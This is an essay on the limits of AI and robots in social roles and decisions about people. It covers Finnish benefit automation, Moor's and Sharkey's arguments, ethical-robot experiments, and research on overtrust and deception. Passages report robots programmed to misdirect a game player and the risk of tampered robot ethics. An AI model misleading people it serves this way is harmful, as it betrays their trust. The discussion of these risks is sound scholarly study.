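# Limits on the social roles and decision-making powers of AI systems: human control of and responsibility for decisions about people

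## What it means for a machine to make a decision about a person

Public agencies, banks, employers and health services use computer systems in decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Sometimes an employee reads the output and then decides, and sometimes the output is itself the decision and nobody at the organisation looks at the case unless the person complains. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about how far computers should be allowed to make such decisions. The debate now also covers robots designed to teach children or look after old people.

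In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017), the roboticist Amanda Sharkey argued that, given what robots could do then or would soon be able to do, people should limit robots' social roles and decision-making powers and keep control of and responsibility for decisions that affect human lives. Her main reason was that such decisions need moral judgement and an understanding of social situations, which she thought robots lacked. She added that robots that appear socially competent make the existing risks of automated decisions more widespread.

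A social role here is a position that carries recognised authority over people or duties towards them, such as teacher, carer, judge or manager. Most machines that decide about people are back-office programs rather than robots working as teachers. Deciding a benefit claim is a simple example of what they do.

### One claim, five arrangements

Suppose a student in Finland applies for financial aid. She is enrolled on a course and has a part-time job, and the rules cap how much she may earn. Her claim goes to Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution. An agency like Kela could handle the claim in any of five ways.

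1. A person decides alone. An official reads the application, looks up her enrolment and income, applies the rules and signs the decision. A computer may store the file, but it produces no outcome.
2. A system recommends and a person decides. Software works out her entitlement and suggests a refusal. The official can follow the suggestion or depart from it.
3. A system decides unless a person objects. Software issues a refusal that becomes final if nobody challenges it in time.
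4. A system decides and a person hears appeals. The refusal takes effect at once, and an official looks at the case only if she appeals.
5. A system decides alone. No official sees the claim beforehand, and none stands behind the decision afterwards.

The student is the affected person, meaning the one about whom somebody or something decides. An official whose job is to check, confirm or override the software's output is a reviewer. Software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person with authority to decide is decision support. An automated decision is one whose outcome a computer system produces, with or without a person confirming it. (European law has a narrower category, the "solely automated" decision, for cases with no meaningful human involvement.)

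The same software can support an official's decision or in effect make it, depending on how the official uses it. An official who weighs a suggested refusal against the file is using decision support, while one who confirms suggestion after suggestion without opening the files is only signing automated decisions. Even a conscientious reviewer may lack the information to assess a suggestion. Judges in several US states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, they did not fully understand how the software calculated the probabilities, because the algorithm was proprietary.

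Kela mixes several of these arrangements. Its AI tools sort attachments and Kela passes them to benefit specialists, who still make the decisions. But according to the list that Kela updated in June 2026, software awards student aid without human input when the award matches the application. The letter tells the student that the decision was automatic and how to appeal. Some student-aid decisions instead go out as proposals, which become final unless the student asks for a review. An agency could give the job of objecting to an official instead of the student. That would be a very different safeguard, because the official knows the rules and has seen other cases, while the student may not notice that anything is wrong.

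Finnish law allows automated decisions only if the affected person can demand a correction free of charge and the authority must process the demand. The Finnish pension insurer Varma cites this rule in *Adoption decision*, a document on automating changes to the income on which self-employed people's pension insurance is based. The rule excludes the fifth arrangement on paper, but in practice it protects only people who demand a correction, so if the student accepts a mistaken refusal, the system has decided alone.

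Usually one organisation, the developer, builds the software and another, the deployer, uses it to make decisions about people. In April 2025 Kela chose PricewaterhouseCoopers Business Services to rebuild its benefit systems with Salesforce technology. Kela's *Background, solutions and data security of the Eepos programme* explains that developing the reform in-house would have taken roughly 15 to 30 years and required expertise outside the agency's core competence. The student deals only with Kela. The programmers who help determine in advance how the software will handle her case will probably never learn what it did.

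### Whether the machine decides anything

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) responded to the doubt that software decides at all by separating two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out which options exist, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis. Nobody denies that a computer can make decisions in the narrow sense, since even a tossed coin can. Moor claimed that some computers already made them in the broad sense.

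Moor's example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms stood for configurations of pieces and squares. It played many games, some against itself, adjusting the weights and trying new terms, until it beat a human champion. A person could choose moves with the same polynomial, only more slowly, and we would call that deciding. Moor answered the objection that real decisions are conscious by pointing out that people choose their clothes, or steer through heavy traffic, without being aware of deciding anything.

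This seems right about checkers, but Kela's software fits the broad sense less well. Kela states that its automated decisions use no rules derived from machine learning or statistical modelling, only legislation applied to undisputed facts. When somebody receives a pension, for instance, a software robot checks whether the pension removes the household's right to housing allowance and, if so, stops or corrects the allowance. Kela explains that the robot follows processing rules that people defined beforehand. Those people weighed the options when they wrote the rules, so the program decides only in the narrow sense, and the broad decision belongs to the rule-writers and the program together. A model that has learned from past data how to rank job applicants is closer to Samuel's player, because no person set its weights.

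Institutions have an interest in how an automated decision is defined. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, Britain's benefits department has stressed that it does not make automated decisions and only uses automation to replace rules-based processing steps. The charity replied that automation was leading, in many cases, to significant errors in decisions. If an automated step sets the amount of a benefit and an official then issues it, the department can truthfully deny that a computer took the final decision, even though the claimant gets the computer's figure. That is a good reason to define an automated decision by what determines the outcome rather than by who signs it.

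The opposite mistake is to credit the computer with decisions that people made. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Managers had decided whether to cut jobs, how many to cut and by what criterion. When someone claims that "the system decided", it helps to ask which of the decisions the system made.

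### Ability and power

Moor distinguished the ability to make a decision, which is competence, from the power to make it, which requires being in the right situation and having the authority. In his view, a benefits manager who insists that the computer decides nothing because people are using it to decide confuses the two. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a US president, but only one person at a time has the power to, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker. People can give a computer power in a similar way.

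Britain and Australia have statutes that allow computers to make decisions about benefit claims. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a decision of the Secretary of State to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists a comparable Australian provision, under which the Secretary may arrange for computer programs to make decisions. A contributor to the barristers' magazine *Counsel* interprets the British section as presuming that humans are responsible for the computers, and warns that a system without accountability and human oversight may amount to an unlawful delegation of authority.

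A program's ability to make good decisions is separate from its power to make them. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, recommended drugs for bacterial infections by applying more than 200 rules, and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. It had no power over treatment, since it only advised physicians who asked, and even a score of 100% would not have entitled it to prescribe. A program with a faulty income rule and a direct connection to the payment system has the power to determine what people are paid but lacks the ability to do so correctly.

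Moor held that how capable a computer is at making decisions is an empirical question. Where a decision is clearly right or wrong, as in picking a winning horse, the evidence is the computer's track record. Where the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, people have to examine the justifications offered. But software could outperform every official at Kela and still have no power to refuse the student anything until a legislature or an agency granted it. An argument for limits based on the machine's poor judgement therefore weakens as the machine improves, while an argument about who should hold power over a person may still hold.

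Moor's comparison with the president is incomplete. Voters delegate power to someone who can explain a decision and lose office over it, whereas computers, as Moor acknowledges, bear no legal or moral responsibility for their decisions. The 1998 Act therefore gives a benefits computer less authority than an official has, because its output takes legal effect but an officer answers for its operation. Still, Moor writes that "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control," and the computer has enough power to stop the student's money.

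### Where machines hold this power now

Software already makes a large and growing share of welfare decisions. *Clear News* (2026), a translated Finnish news bulletin from Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, reports that about 20% of decision-making at Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, was automated in early 2026, and that a new information system costing almost 600 million euros is meant to raise the share to about 80%. Kela's own list of automated decisions gives no percentages, but it includes awarding child benefit and the maternity grant, and cancelling the basic unemployment allowance when the maximum payment period ends.

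Sweden may move more slowly. A 2026 Swedish review found that more steps in social insurance could be automated, according to the response from the agency Försäkringskassan. The review also found that the design of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and the upkeep of old IT systems hold automation back, so politicians may expect more than the agencies can deliver. That warning applies to plans like Finland's 80%.

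*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a credit model turns data about an applicant into a score and a threshold turns the score into an outcome, so that a lender can refuse a loan within minutes. Online recruitment can also work without human intervention, and fraud software deactivates the accounts of drivers who find work through an app. Counts like the Finnish one are hard to find for lending, hiring or medicine. Kela's health-related decisions are administrative, not clinical. Its software reviews sickness allowance using salary data from the employer and handles decisions on European Health Insurance Cards.

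### Limiting a decision, a kind of decision or a role

A legislature or agency can hold back some of this power at different scales, the smallest of which is the single decision. An official might take the student's claim out of the automatic queue because she has written to say that her employer misreported her wages. Finnish law also allows a case to be split, so that an official can consider the factors that call for judgement in that person's case and software may then complete the decision.

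More often, the limit applies to a kind of decision. Finland's main rule, as Varma cites it, permits automation where nothing in a matter needs case-by-case consideration. The news bulletin gives social assistance, the Finnish benefit of last resort, as an example of a discretionary benefit that the law keeps from full automation. Yet software at Kela refuses social assistance when the applicant has not sent in bank statements and nothing else prevents automatic processing. This is compatible with the rule because noticing a missing document takes no discretion, but it means the limit applies to certain steps rather than to the benefit as a whole. The software also refuses an applicant who sent nothing because she was in hospital, unless it checks for illness.

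Some limits depend instead on the kind of decision. Under Kela's separate principle for artificial intelligence, people always remain the ultimate decision-makers in significant decisions about a customer. Ending someone's unemployment allowance is surely significant, yet Kela automates it in some cases. The principle and the practice are consistent only if software that applies fixed rules does not count as artificial intelligence. Moor's answer to the question in his title was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them. He accepted that this would exclude very little, because people seldom change their basic goals.

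Sharkey went further and argued for limits on whole roles. A robot teacher would have to decide when to praise children and when to punish or restrain them. A robot carer might have to decide whether to pass on an old person's private information, or whether to stop them doing something risky. Nobody can list such decisions in advance, because they arise from being in charge of people all day. If a school only forbids a machine to punish pupils, the machine may still run the lesson and face hard cases that nobody foresaw. Keeping machines out of the teacher's post prevents this, but the school also loses whatever a machine could have done harmlessly in that post.

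Limiting which decisions a machine can make does not protect the role those decisions belong to. Kela is not proposing to appoint a machine as a benefits official, and every decision it automates may pass the Finnish test. Even so, around 1,000 jobs could be lost, according to the bulletin, in which the social policy professor Minna van Gerven also warns that machine decisions can reduce human judgement. The official's post would still be closed to machines, but the person holding it would have much less to decide.

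## Whether machines have the moral competence that social roles demand

Moral competence is the ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation, judge it well, act on that judgement and give reasons for it. Sharkey argues that robots lack this competence and that their social roles should therefore be limited. She made this argument while commenting on one of five rules for robotics that came out of a British research council's retreat.

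In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and another research council convened people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group put its rules online in 2011, and they appear almost unchanged in *Principles of Robotics* (2016), by Boden, Bryson and colleagues. The rule that Sharkey discussed is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents" and that people should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. The group wanted to move away from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which address robots as if they were people. It thought real rules should bind the people who design, sell and use robots, because a robot is just a tool and at least one human is always responsible for what it does.

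Sharkey agreed with this but objected that the principle gives no reason for denying that robots are responsible, and no guidance on where people should use them. A care home could follow it fully and still leave residents with hardly any company except machines. She pointed out that Britain's Human Rights Act does not explicitly protect them from that.

### The argument and how far it reaches

Her own argument for limits goes roughly like this:

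1. Some social roles require moral judgement of ambiguous social situations.
2. Robots lack the understanding that such judgement takes, and will probably lack it in the near future.
3. So people should not put robots in those roles.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a poor judge may still be better than anyone else available. But the argument does depend on robots lacking the understanding.

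Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, was concerned with situations that call for judgement and have no single correct answer. A cash machine does not face such situations, because there is one right amount to pay out. An autopilot does not face them either, because it deals with the aircraft's physical surroundings rather than with what people mean by their behaviour. A classroom robot, however, has to gather its own information through its sensors and interpret it on the spot. If two boys are wrestling on the floor, they may be playing or one may be bullying the other, and the robot cannot tell which from the school rules. Sharkey thought even a robot bartender would need moral competence, because it would have to judge whom to stop serving.

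Sharkey contrasted the classroom robot with a medical program that receives its information off-line and never has to interpret a live social situation. By that test, her argument would not apply to most of the software at a benefits agency like Kela. But a decision made from a file can still be ambiguous. Kela's automatic student-aid awards are close to what a cash machine does, while reasonable officials could disagree about what an applicant for discretionary social assistance needs. Ambiguity therefore seems a better test than whether the situation is live, and it fits Sharkey's wider advice to minimise algorithmic decisions wherever a situation requires human judgement.

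### Why Sharkey doubted that robots could judge

Her main reason was biological. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, she traced morality to the chemistry of attachment in mammals. Brain chemicals such as oxytocin extend an animal's concern for its own safety to its close kin, and social mammals also suffer when others exclude them or disapprove of them. Some even seem to have a sense of fairness. Capuchin monkeys working for treats refused to continue when they saw another monkey get a better treat for the same work. A robot feels nothing if someone removes one of its wheels, so it has no concern for itself that could extend to others, and programmers can only make it behave as if it cared.

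This may well explain how mammals came to be moral, but a machine might still reach good judgements by another route. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Sharkey discusses, suggested that robots would need less empathy than people do because they have no selfish impulses for empathy to restrain. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, pointed out that a chess program plays well without being conscious, and proposed that a robot could infer what people need instead of sharing their feelings. The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that empathy is necessary for morality, but he holds that moral judgement and motivation require emotions of some kind. His evidence comes from human beings, though, and a machine could be built differently.

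The biological argument works better as a doubt about machines' motives. A carer who would feel awful about neglecting a resident has a reason to check on her even when it isn't on the rota. A robot does so only if its programming or training makes it.

Sharkey's other reason was that robots depend on their designers. She took this from Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, who call computers and robots "human-tethered". Someone who holds a door for a person carrying a package does a good deed, but a sensor that opens the door does not. Sharkey applied this to robots that learn too, because people choose their training and decide to release them. This dependence is a good reason not to let people shift blame onto robots, but it has little bearing on how well a robot judges. The sensor may open the door at the right moment and still deserve no credit. People also get much of their morality from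 parents and teachers who chose how to bring them up.

Sharkey also gave the plainer reason that nobody had produced a convincing example of a robot with a general grasp of right and wrong, though she admitted that she could not rule one out in future. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, accused the EPSRC group of treating what most robots currently are as what robots must always be. Sharkey's argument mostly avoids this mistake, but it rests on evidence that can go out of date.

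### Four kinds of ethical agent

Moor offered a scale for judging how far a machine has got. It has four levels:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right money without any representation of honesty.
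- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor described such a machine as acting from ethics and not merely according to it.
- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about things. A normal adult human is the standard example.

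Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents and leave open the question of full ones. In 2009 he still regarded a sophisticated explicit agent as science fiction.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield and his co-authors Blum and Liu connected a small wheeled robot to a simulator that modelled the robot and everything moving around it. Every half second, the simulator tested about 30 possible next moves and predicted what would happen over the following ten seconds. In the paper's simplified example, each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision. If a nearby human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chose a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move least dangerous for the human, even at some risk to itself.

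A second robot represented the human, and a virtual square 60 centimetres across represented a hole in the ground. The first robot intercepted the "human" in every run. The team then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Its program had no way of ranking the two, and because it recalculated every half second, the robot sometimes switched back and forth between them until it was too late to save either. Its rescues were partly luck, since small differences in starting position and timing meant the simulator sometimes detected one danger before the other.

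In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield classed this robot as an explicit ethical agent because it predicts consequences and uses an ethical rule to choose between them. He also called it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot do otherwise and cannot justify what it did. Sharkey put it closer to a cash machine, since it handles one kind of situation and offers no reasons. She seems to be right on Moor's definition. An explicit agent should cope with a variety of situations and resolve conflicts, and this robot failed when two rescues conflicted.

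A later experiment by Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield supports the same conclusion. They programmed a robot to help a player in a shell game by signalling when the player was heading for the wrong shell. They then programmed one version to race the player to the prize and another to send the player the wrong way. They concluded that it was just as easy to make a robot unethical as ethical. So any ethics these robots had came from the goals the programmers gave them.

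Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is harder to classify. It is software that checks every proposed use of lethal force by an armed military robot. It blocks attacks that violate stored constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, as well as attacks that the rules permit but do not require. It then compares the expected collateral damage with a table of how much is acceptable for a target of that military importance. Arkin tested it only in simulation. Sharkey allowed that this weighing might make the governor an explicit agent, but she leaned towards calling it implicit because it works only on the battlefield and the people who set it up largely fix its answers in advance.

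Those answers depend on how good the rules are. One rule of engagement in Kosovo allowed soldiers to fire on a person "about to commit" an act endangering life if there was no other way to prevent it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias objected that applying this rule requires understanding what the person intends, which a list of constraints does not provide. He also observed that a soldier can refuse an immoral order, while the governor cannot question its instructions.

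MedEthEx, by Susan and Michael Anderson, was perhaps the closest thing to an explicit agent in this period. It used cases that people had already judged to learn how to weigh a doctor's duties when a patient refuses treatment. It learned, roughly, that the doctor should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or forgo a major benefit. This general principle settles a real conflict between duties, but it applies to only one type of dilemma, and people had to describe each case to the program in terms of those duties.

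### Build ethical robots, or keep robots out

Sharkey considered two responses to the limited moral competence of machines. Researchers could keep trying to build ethical robots, or people could keep robots out of situations that demand moral decisions. She saw benefits in both but thought the second was more responsible.

The philosopher Wendell Wallach had defended building such machines partly because tests would show what they lose by lacking emotions or consciousness. Sharkey replied that developers want to display their machine's strengths, not look for its weaknesses. She added that the weaknesses are usually obvious without tests. For example, nobody needs an experiment to learn that a robot programmed to keep others out of a hole will not stop them from running out of energy. She also argued that nobody should leave children with a robot nanny for long periods just to find out whether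 it harms them.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argued that nobody had given a good reason to build artificial moral agents. They defined these as robots that reason morally about more than safety, without real-time human input. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, though academics could go on studying them.

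Much of their case depends on distinguishing a morally charged setting from a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator makes the decision. People can make a dangerous machine safer by adding a guard, as they do with lawnmowers, or by restricting where it operates. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but this did not matter because it could only play the board game Go.

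Replying in *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan agreed that a toaster only has to be safe. They argued that safety is not enough when a machine could rescue someone and fails to, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. A driverless car that is about to hit somebody has no time to consult a person. Restricting such cars to sealed-off zones would leave people elsewhere exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous.

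Formosa and Ryan distinguish moral agents that work in one domain from general-purpose ones that could handle almost any situation, and say that engineers could already build simple domain-specific ones. Their example is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the engineers decided beforehand that only the number of pedestrians matters, and the car just applies that rule. Someone has to make a moral choice before such a car goes on the road, but that does not mean the car needs moral competence.

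The patient who refuses medicine is a better example, because nobody can list every possible refusal in advance, but there is usually time to call a nurse. Formosa and Ryan would let the machine judge where handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or "too inefficient". That last condition could cover nearly every decision in an understaffed care home, so it needs a much stricter definition than they give it.

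Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that this depends on how many decisions people hand over, and that people will still get plenty of practice in relationships, in choosing how to live, and even in video games. That seems a fair answer for people in general, but it is less reassuring about carers, who learn to handle a frightened patient's refusal mainly by doing it on the job.

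Winfield himself came to doubt the project for a different reason, which was that unscrupulous people might tamper with a robot's ethics. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he wrote that this risk raised very serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. The shell-game robots show why he was worried. This objection does not weaken as robots become more capable, because they can then do more damage if their goals are corrupted.

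### What language models change

All these arguments were first made about machines that could do very little. Sharkey noted in 2017 that robots still had no robust understanding of natural language. Moor thought machines' lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to ethical robots. Language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, have since weakened both objections considerably. A current model can discuss a refused medicine, a playground fight and an unfair pay rise in one conversation, bring up considerations the questioner left out, and give reasons for its advice.

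Malle proposed something like this route in 2015, suggesting that robots could acquire norms by browsing novels, conversations and films while people corrected their inferences. Sharkey found such proposals very general, and the one working example she discussed was tiny. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison rewarded a program for following the steps of crowd-written stories about fetching a drug from a pharmacy, and it learned to get the drug without stealing it. Sharkey asked whether anyone could scale this up to moral values in general. Developers have since scaled the method up, at least for talking about morality, by training models on vastly more text and then adjusting them using human feedback.

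According to Malle, a morally competent robot would need words for right and wrong and a set of norms to apply. It would also have to judge and perhaps feel, decide and act on its judgements, and explain them to others. Sharkey wrote in 2017 that no artificial system came anywhere near meeting these requirements. Today's models plainly have the vocabulary and can communicate, and they can apply many norms to a case that someone describes to them. Their fluent text is much weaker evidence about whether they feel anything or how a machine will act.

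Action matters most for a social role. In a June 2025 talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) said that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and that there probably would not be for some years. Language models may still be good at written dilemmas, because whoever writes the dilemma has already picked out the morally important facts. If a teacher asks a model what to do about a boy whose classmate has been tormenting him for weeks, the teacher has done the difficult part by noticing the torment. A robot in the classroom would see two boys wrestling. Connecting a language model to the robot's cameras and motors would give it much better advice, but the advice would be about the wrong situation if the robot had misread the scene. High marks on written dilemmas should therefore count more when judging whether a model can handle a benefits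 agency's letters than when judging whether a robot can work in a classroom.

Language models also undermine Sharkey's claim that people can usually identify a machine's limits without testing it. That was true of Winfield's robot, whose ethical rule fits into a few lines, but nobody can tell from a language model's billions of numerical settings how it will respond to a crying child. Wallach was therefore right that people have to test such machines, though Sharkey's suspicion of developers who test their own products is still reasonable. A useful test would have the robot, with no power over the children, watch the same lessons as several experienced teachers, and would compare what each noticed and recommended.

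Moor would have tested a robot's ethics by examining its justifications, as he proposed for other decisions with fuzzy standards. If they were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would establish the robot's competence in that area. This test was sensible when machines could hardly justify anything, but a language model can write equally persuasive defences of punishing a child and of letting the child off. A good justification still has some value because others can examine the reasons and reject bad ones. But it does not alone show that those reasons produced the decision, or that the model would decide the next case the same way.

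### Good answers, understanding and moral agency

Sharkey's argument conflates three things that are better kept separate. A machine gives good moral answers if thoughtful people would accept them. It understands a situation if it grasps why those answers are right, well enough to notice when a small change in the facts should alter them. It is a moral agent if others can properly hold it responsible for what it does. MedEthEx gave good answers to the one dilemma it covered, but nobody thought it was morally responsible for them.

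Good answers matter most to the person who receives them. Understanding matters largely because it makes good answers more likely in cases that nobody foresaw, so it matters far more in a role like teaching than in a cash machine. If a robot handled unforeseen cases well over a long period, it would be hard to keep excluding it merely because its understanding was not the human kind. Moral agency is a separate requirement, because someone has to be responsible for bad decisions, however rare they become. Neither fluent answers nor a good record shows that a machine can bear that responsibility.

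Language models can partly learn from their mistakes. Keith Miller and colleagues argued that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can reconsider them afterwards and reprogram itself to do better, which Winfield's robots could not do. Sharkey likewise held that people reflect on flawed decisions and develop a better moral understanding "in a way that a robot cannot". A language model can criticise its own answer when someone challenges it, and it may keep notes for later, but lasting changes to the model itself normally happen when its developer retrains it. The contrast with people is weaker than it was in 2017, but a teacher who regrets punishing the wrong child can still change her own judgement in a lasting way, which a model normally cannot.

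Some philosophers think that no amount of improvement would make machines morally competent. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines that Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma, or let him die, in which case his organs could save three other people. Adam asks an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow finds this shallow, although it would be sensible to use an app to calculate mortgage payments. He argues that anyone could do that calculation for Adam, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. He also argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it, and an app has not lived a life.

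Sparrow's argument is persuasive about Adam, and making the app more accurate would not answer it. Whether the argument applies to officials is less clear. A student whose aid is in question needs the official to take her circumstances seriously and apply the same standards to her as to everyone else. She does not need the decision to express the official's life history, and might be worried if it did. Teachers and carers are somewhere between Adam and the official, because they have a continuing relationship with the child or old person. The argument therefore supports limits on close personal roles better than it supports limits on administrative decisions.

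Sharkey's first premise still holds, because better machines do not make classrooms less ambiguous. Her second fairly described the robots of 2017, but it is now too strong as a general claim about machines. Language models have a broad command of moral language and can often apply it sensibly. Her argument still supports a demand for evidence. Before a school or care home gives a machine a role full of moral decisions, someone other than the seller should have shown that it judges well in that role, including when nobody has pointed out the problem. This demand justifies a limit on machines' roles, but people should be willing to revise that limit because a machine could one day meet the demand.

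Her point about dependence on designers needs no such revision, since developers still choose the training and deployers still choose where to use the result. It supports keeping people responsible for machines, which is different from keeping machines out of roles. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, saw a possible connection between the two: if humans are responsible and robots are not, then every robot that takes over a person's job replaces a responsible agent with something that is not one.

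## How a machine that seems socially competent misleads people

Sharkey argued for limits partly because she doubted robots' moral competence. She also thought that people would let robots that appear socially competent make decisions they would never leave to an ordinary computer. The danger is that these robots seem to understand more than they do. A more capable machine is therefore not necessarily safer, because its social manner may improve as fast as its judgement.

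Suppose a school tries a robot as a classroom assistant. It turns its head towards whoever is speaking, uses the children's names, answers in fluent sentences and wears a badge that reads "Teaching assistant". In a person, these signs usually go with an understanding of what is happening in the room, so the staff infer that the robot understands it too. They start to trust its judgement, and the children do what it tells them. After a few uneventful weeks, the teacher begins leaving the room and stops asking why the robot sent a boy out, so the robot now has a power to punish that nobody at the school decided to give it.

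This chain can break at any point. The staff might enjoy the robot's manner without believing that it understands anything, or they might believe it and still check. Researchers have mostly tested whether an individual trusts or follows a robot. The claim that institutions will then supervise it less rests more on plausible reasoning than on experiments. (Professional reviewers also over-rely on software with no face or voice, which is called automation bias.)

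### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass claimed that people automatically treat computers as social actors. In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. They gave it an average of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, just as people tend to rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, the students later denied being polite to the computer.

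This was striking because the computer did so little to seem human. It had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Reeves and Nass argued that human brains never evolved a separate response to machines, because for most of human history only living creatures, and mostly people, behaved socially. They concluded that experience with computers would not change how people responded to them.

That conclusion has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original script with 132 people, up from 20 in the original comparison. The average rating was 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar attributes this to social behaviour from a computer no longer being a novelty, as it was in the early 1990s, though she allows that people today may assume the two computers share their data, and so have been polite to both. A preprint, *Generational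 differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Chatbots with a conversational, human-sounding style still make people feel more as if someone is there, but the effects in *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, were generally smaller than in the original.

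People do not respond socially to every machine, and they may get used to particular cues. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers keep producing new cues. Politeness is also different from trust. Someone can thank a chatbot out of habit and still check its answer, or be rude to it and believe everything it says.

### Whether this is deception

One of the EPSRC rules forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and requires designers to make it clear that a robot is a machine. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) found difficulties in three of the five rules. According to their critics, Sorell and Draper define deception as "the intentional creation of false beliefs". They see no deception in care homes using Paro, a furry robot seal, to calm older people, because Paro can comfort people without anybody intending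 them to mistake it for a real seal. They also hold that deceiving people with robots is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates them for his own ends.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person who is deceived rather than on whether anyone meant to deceive them. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly, which is good to eat, because it looks like the inedible monarch, though no one intended to mislead them. Manufacturers make baby dolls as toys, but some people with dementia who receive one as therapy try to feed it or even give up their bed for it. In the same way, someone who believes that a robot cares about her is deceived even if its developers only wanted to entertain her.

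Whether deception requires intent is partly a dispute about a word, but the answer changes what a regulator must do. If it does, the regulator must find out what the developer intended, and a company that only meant to amuse children has not deceived them, even if most of them believe the robot loves them. If it does not, the regulator can ask what users believe and what harm follows. Sharkey and Sharkey object to deception that harms people but not to every illusion, since the audience at a robot show may enjoy being fooled, as at a magic show. They hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harm they should have foreseen. One of their examples of exaggerated marketing describes a robot called Cozmo as having "real emotions".

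Their approach seems better for deciding where to allow robots. If a resident's family visits less often because the robot seems to keep her company, she loses those visits whatever its makers intended. Intent still matters when a court has to decide how much to blame someone. The condition that the harm was foreseeable is also needed, because without it doll-makers would unreasonably be held responsible for what dementia patients believe.

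Sharkey and Sharkey distinguish between believing that a robot cares and believing that it understands. A lonely person who believes that a robot cares may neglect her friends or tell it her secrets. The belief that a robot understands matters more for decisions, because it can lead an authority to put a robot in charge of a class. They cite research in which many teachers were clear that robots could not replace them, but they worry that education authorities short of staff or money might not share that view.

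Language models can now respond sensibly to what people tell them, so the more likely mistake is to overestimate how far this ability extends. For example, a care-home manager who hears a robot talk wisely about a patient who refuses medicine might assume that it would notice a frightened patient hiding a pill.

### Following a robot through smoke

The most often cited experiment on overtrust is a staged fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the brightly coloured robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When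 the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. In smaller follow-ups, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, an experimenter told some people that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

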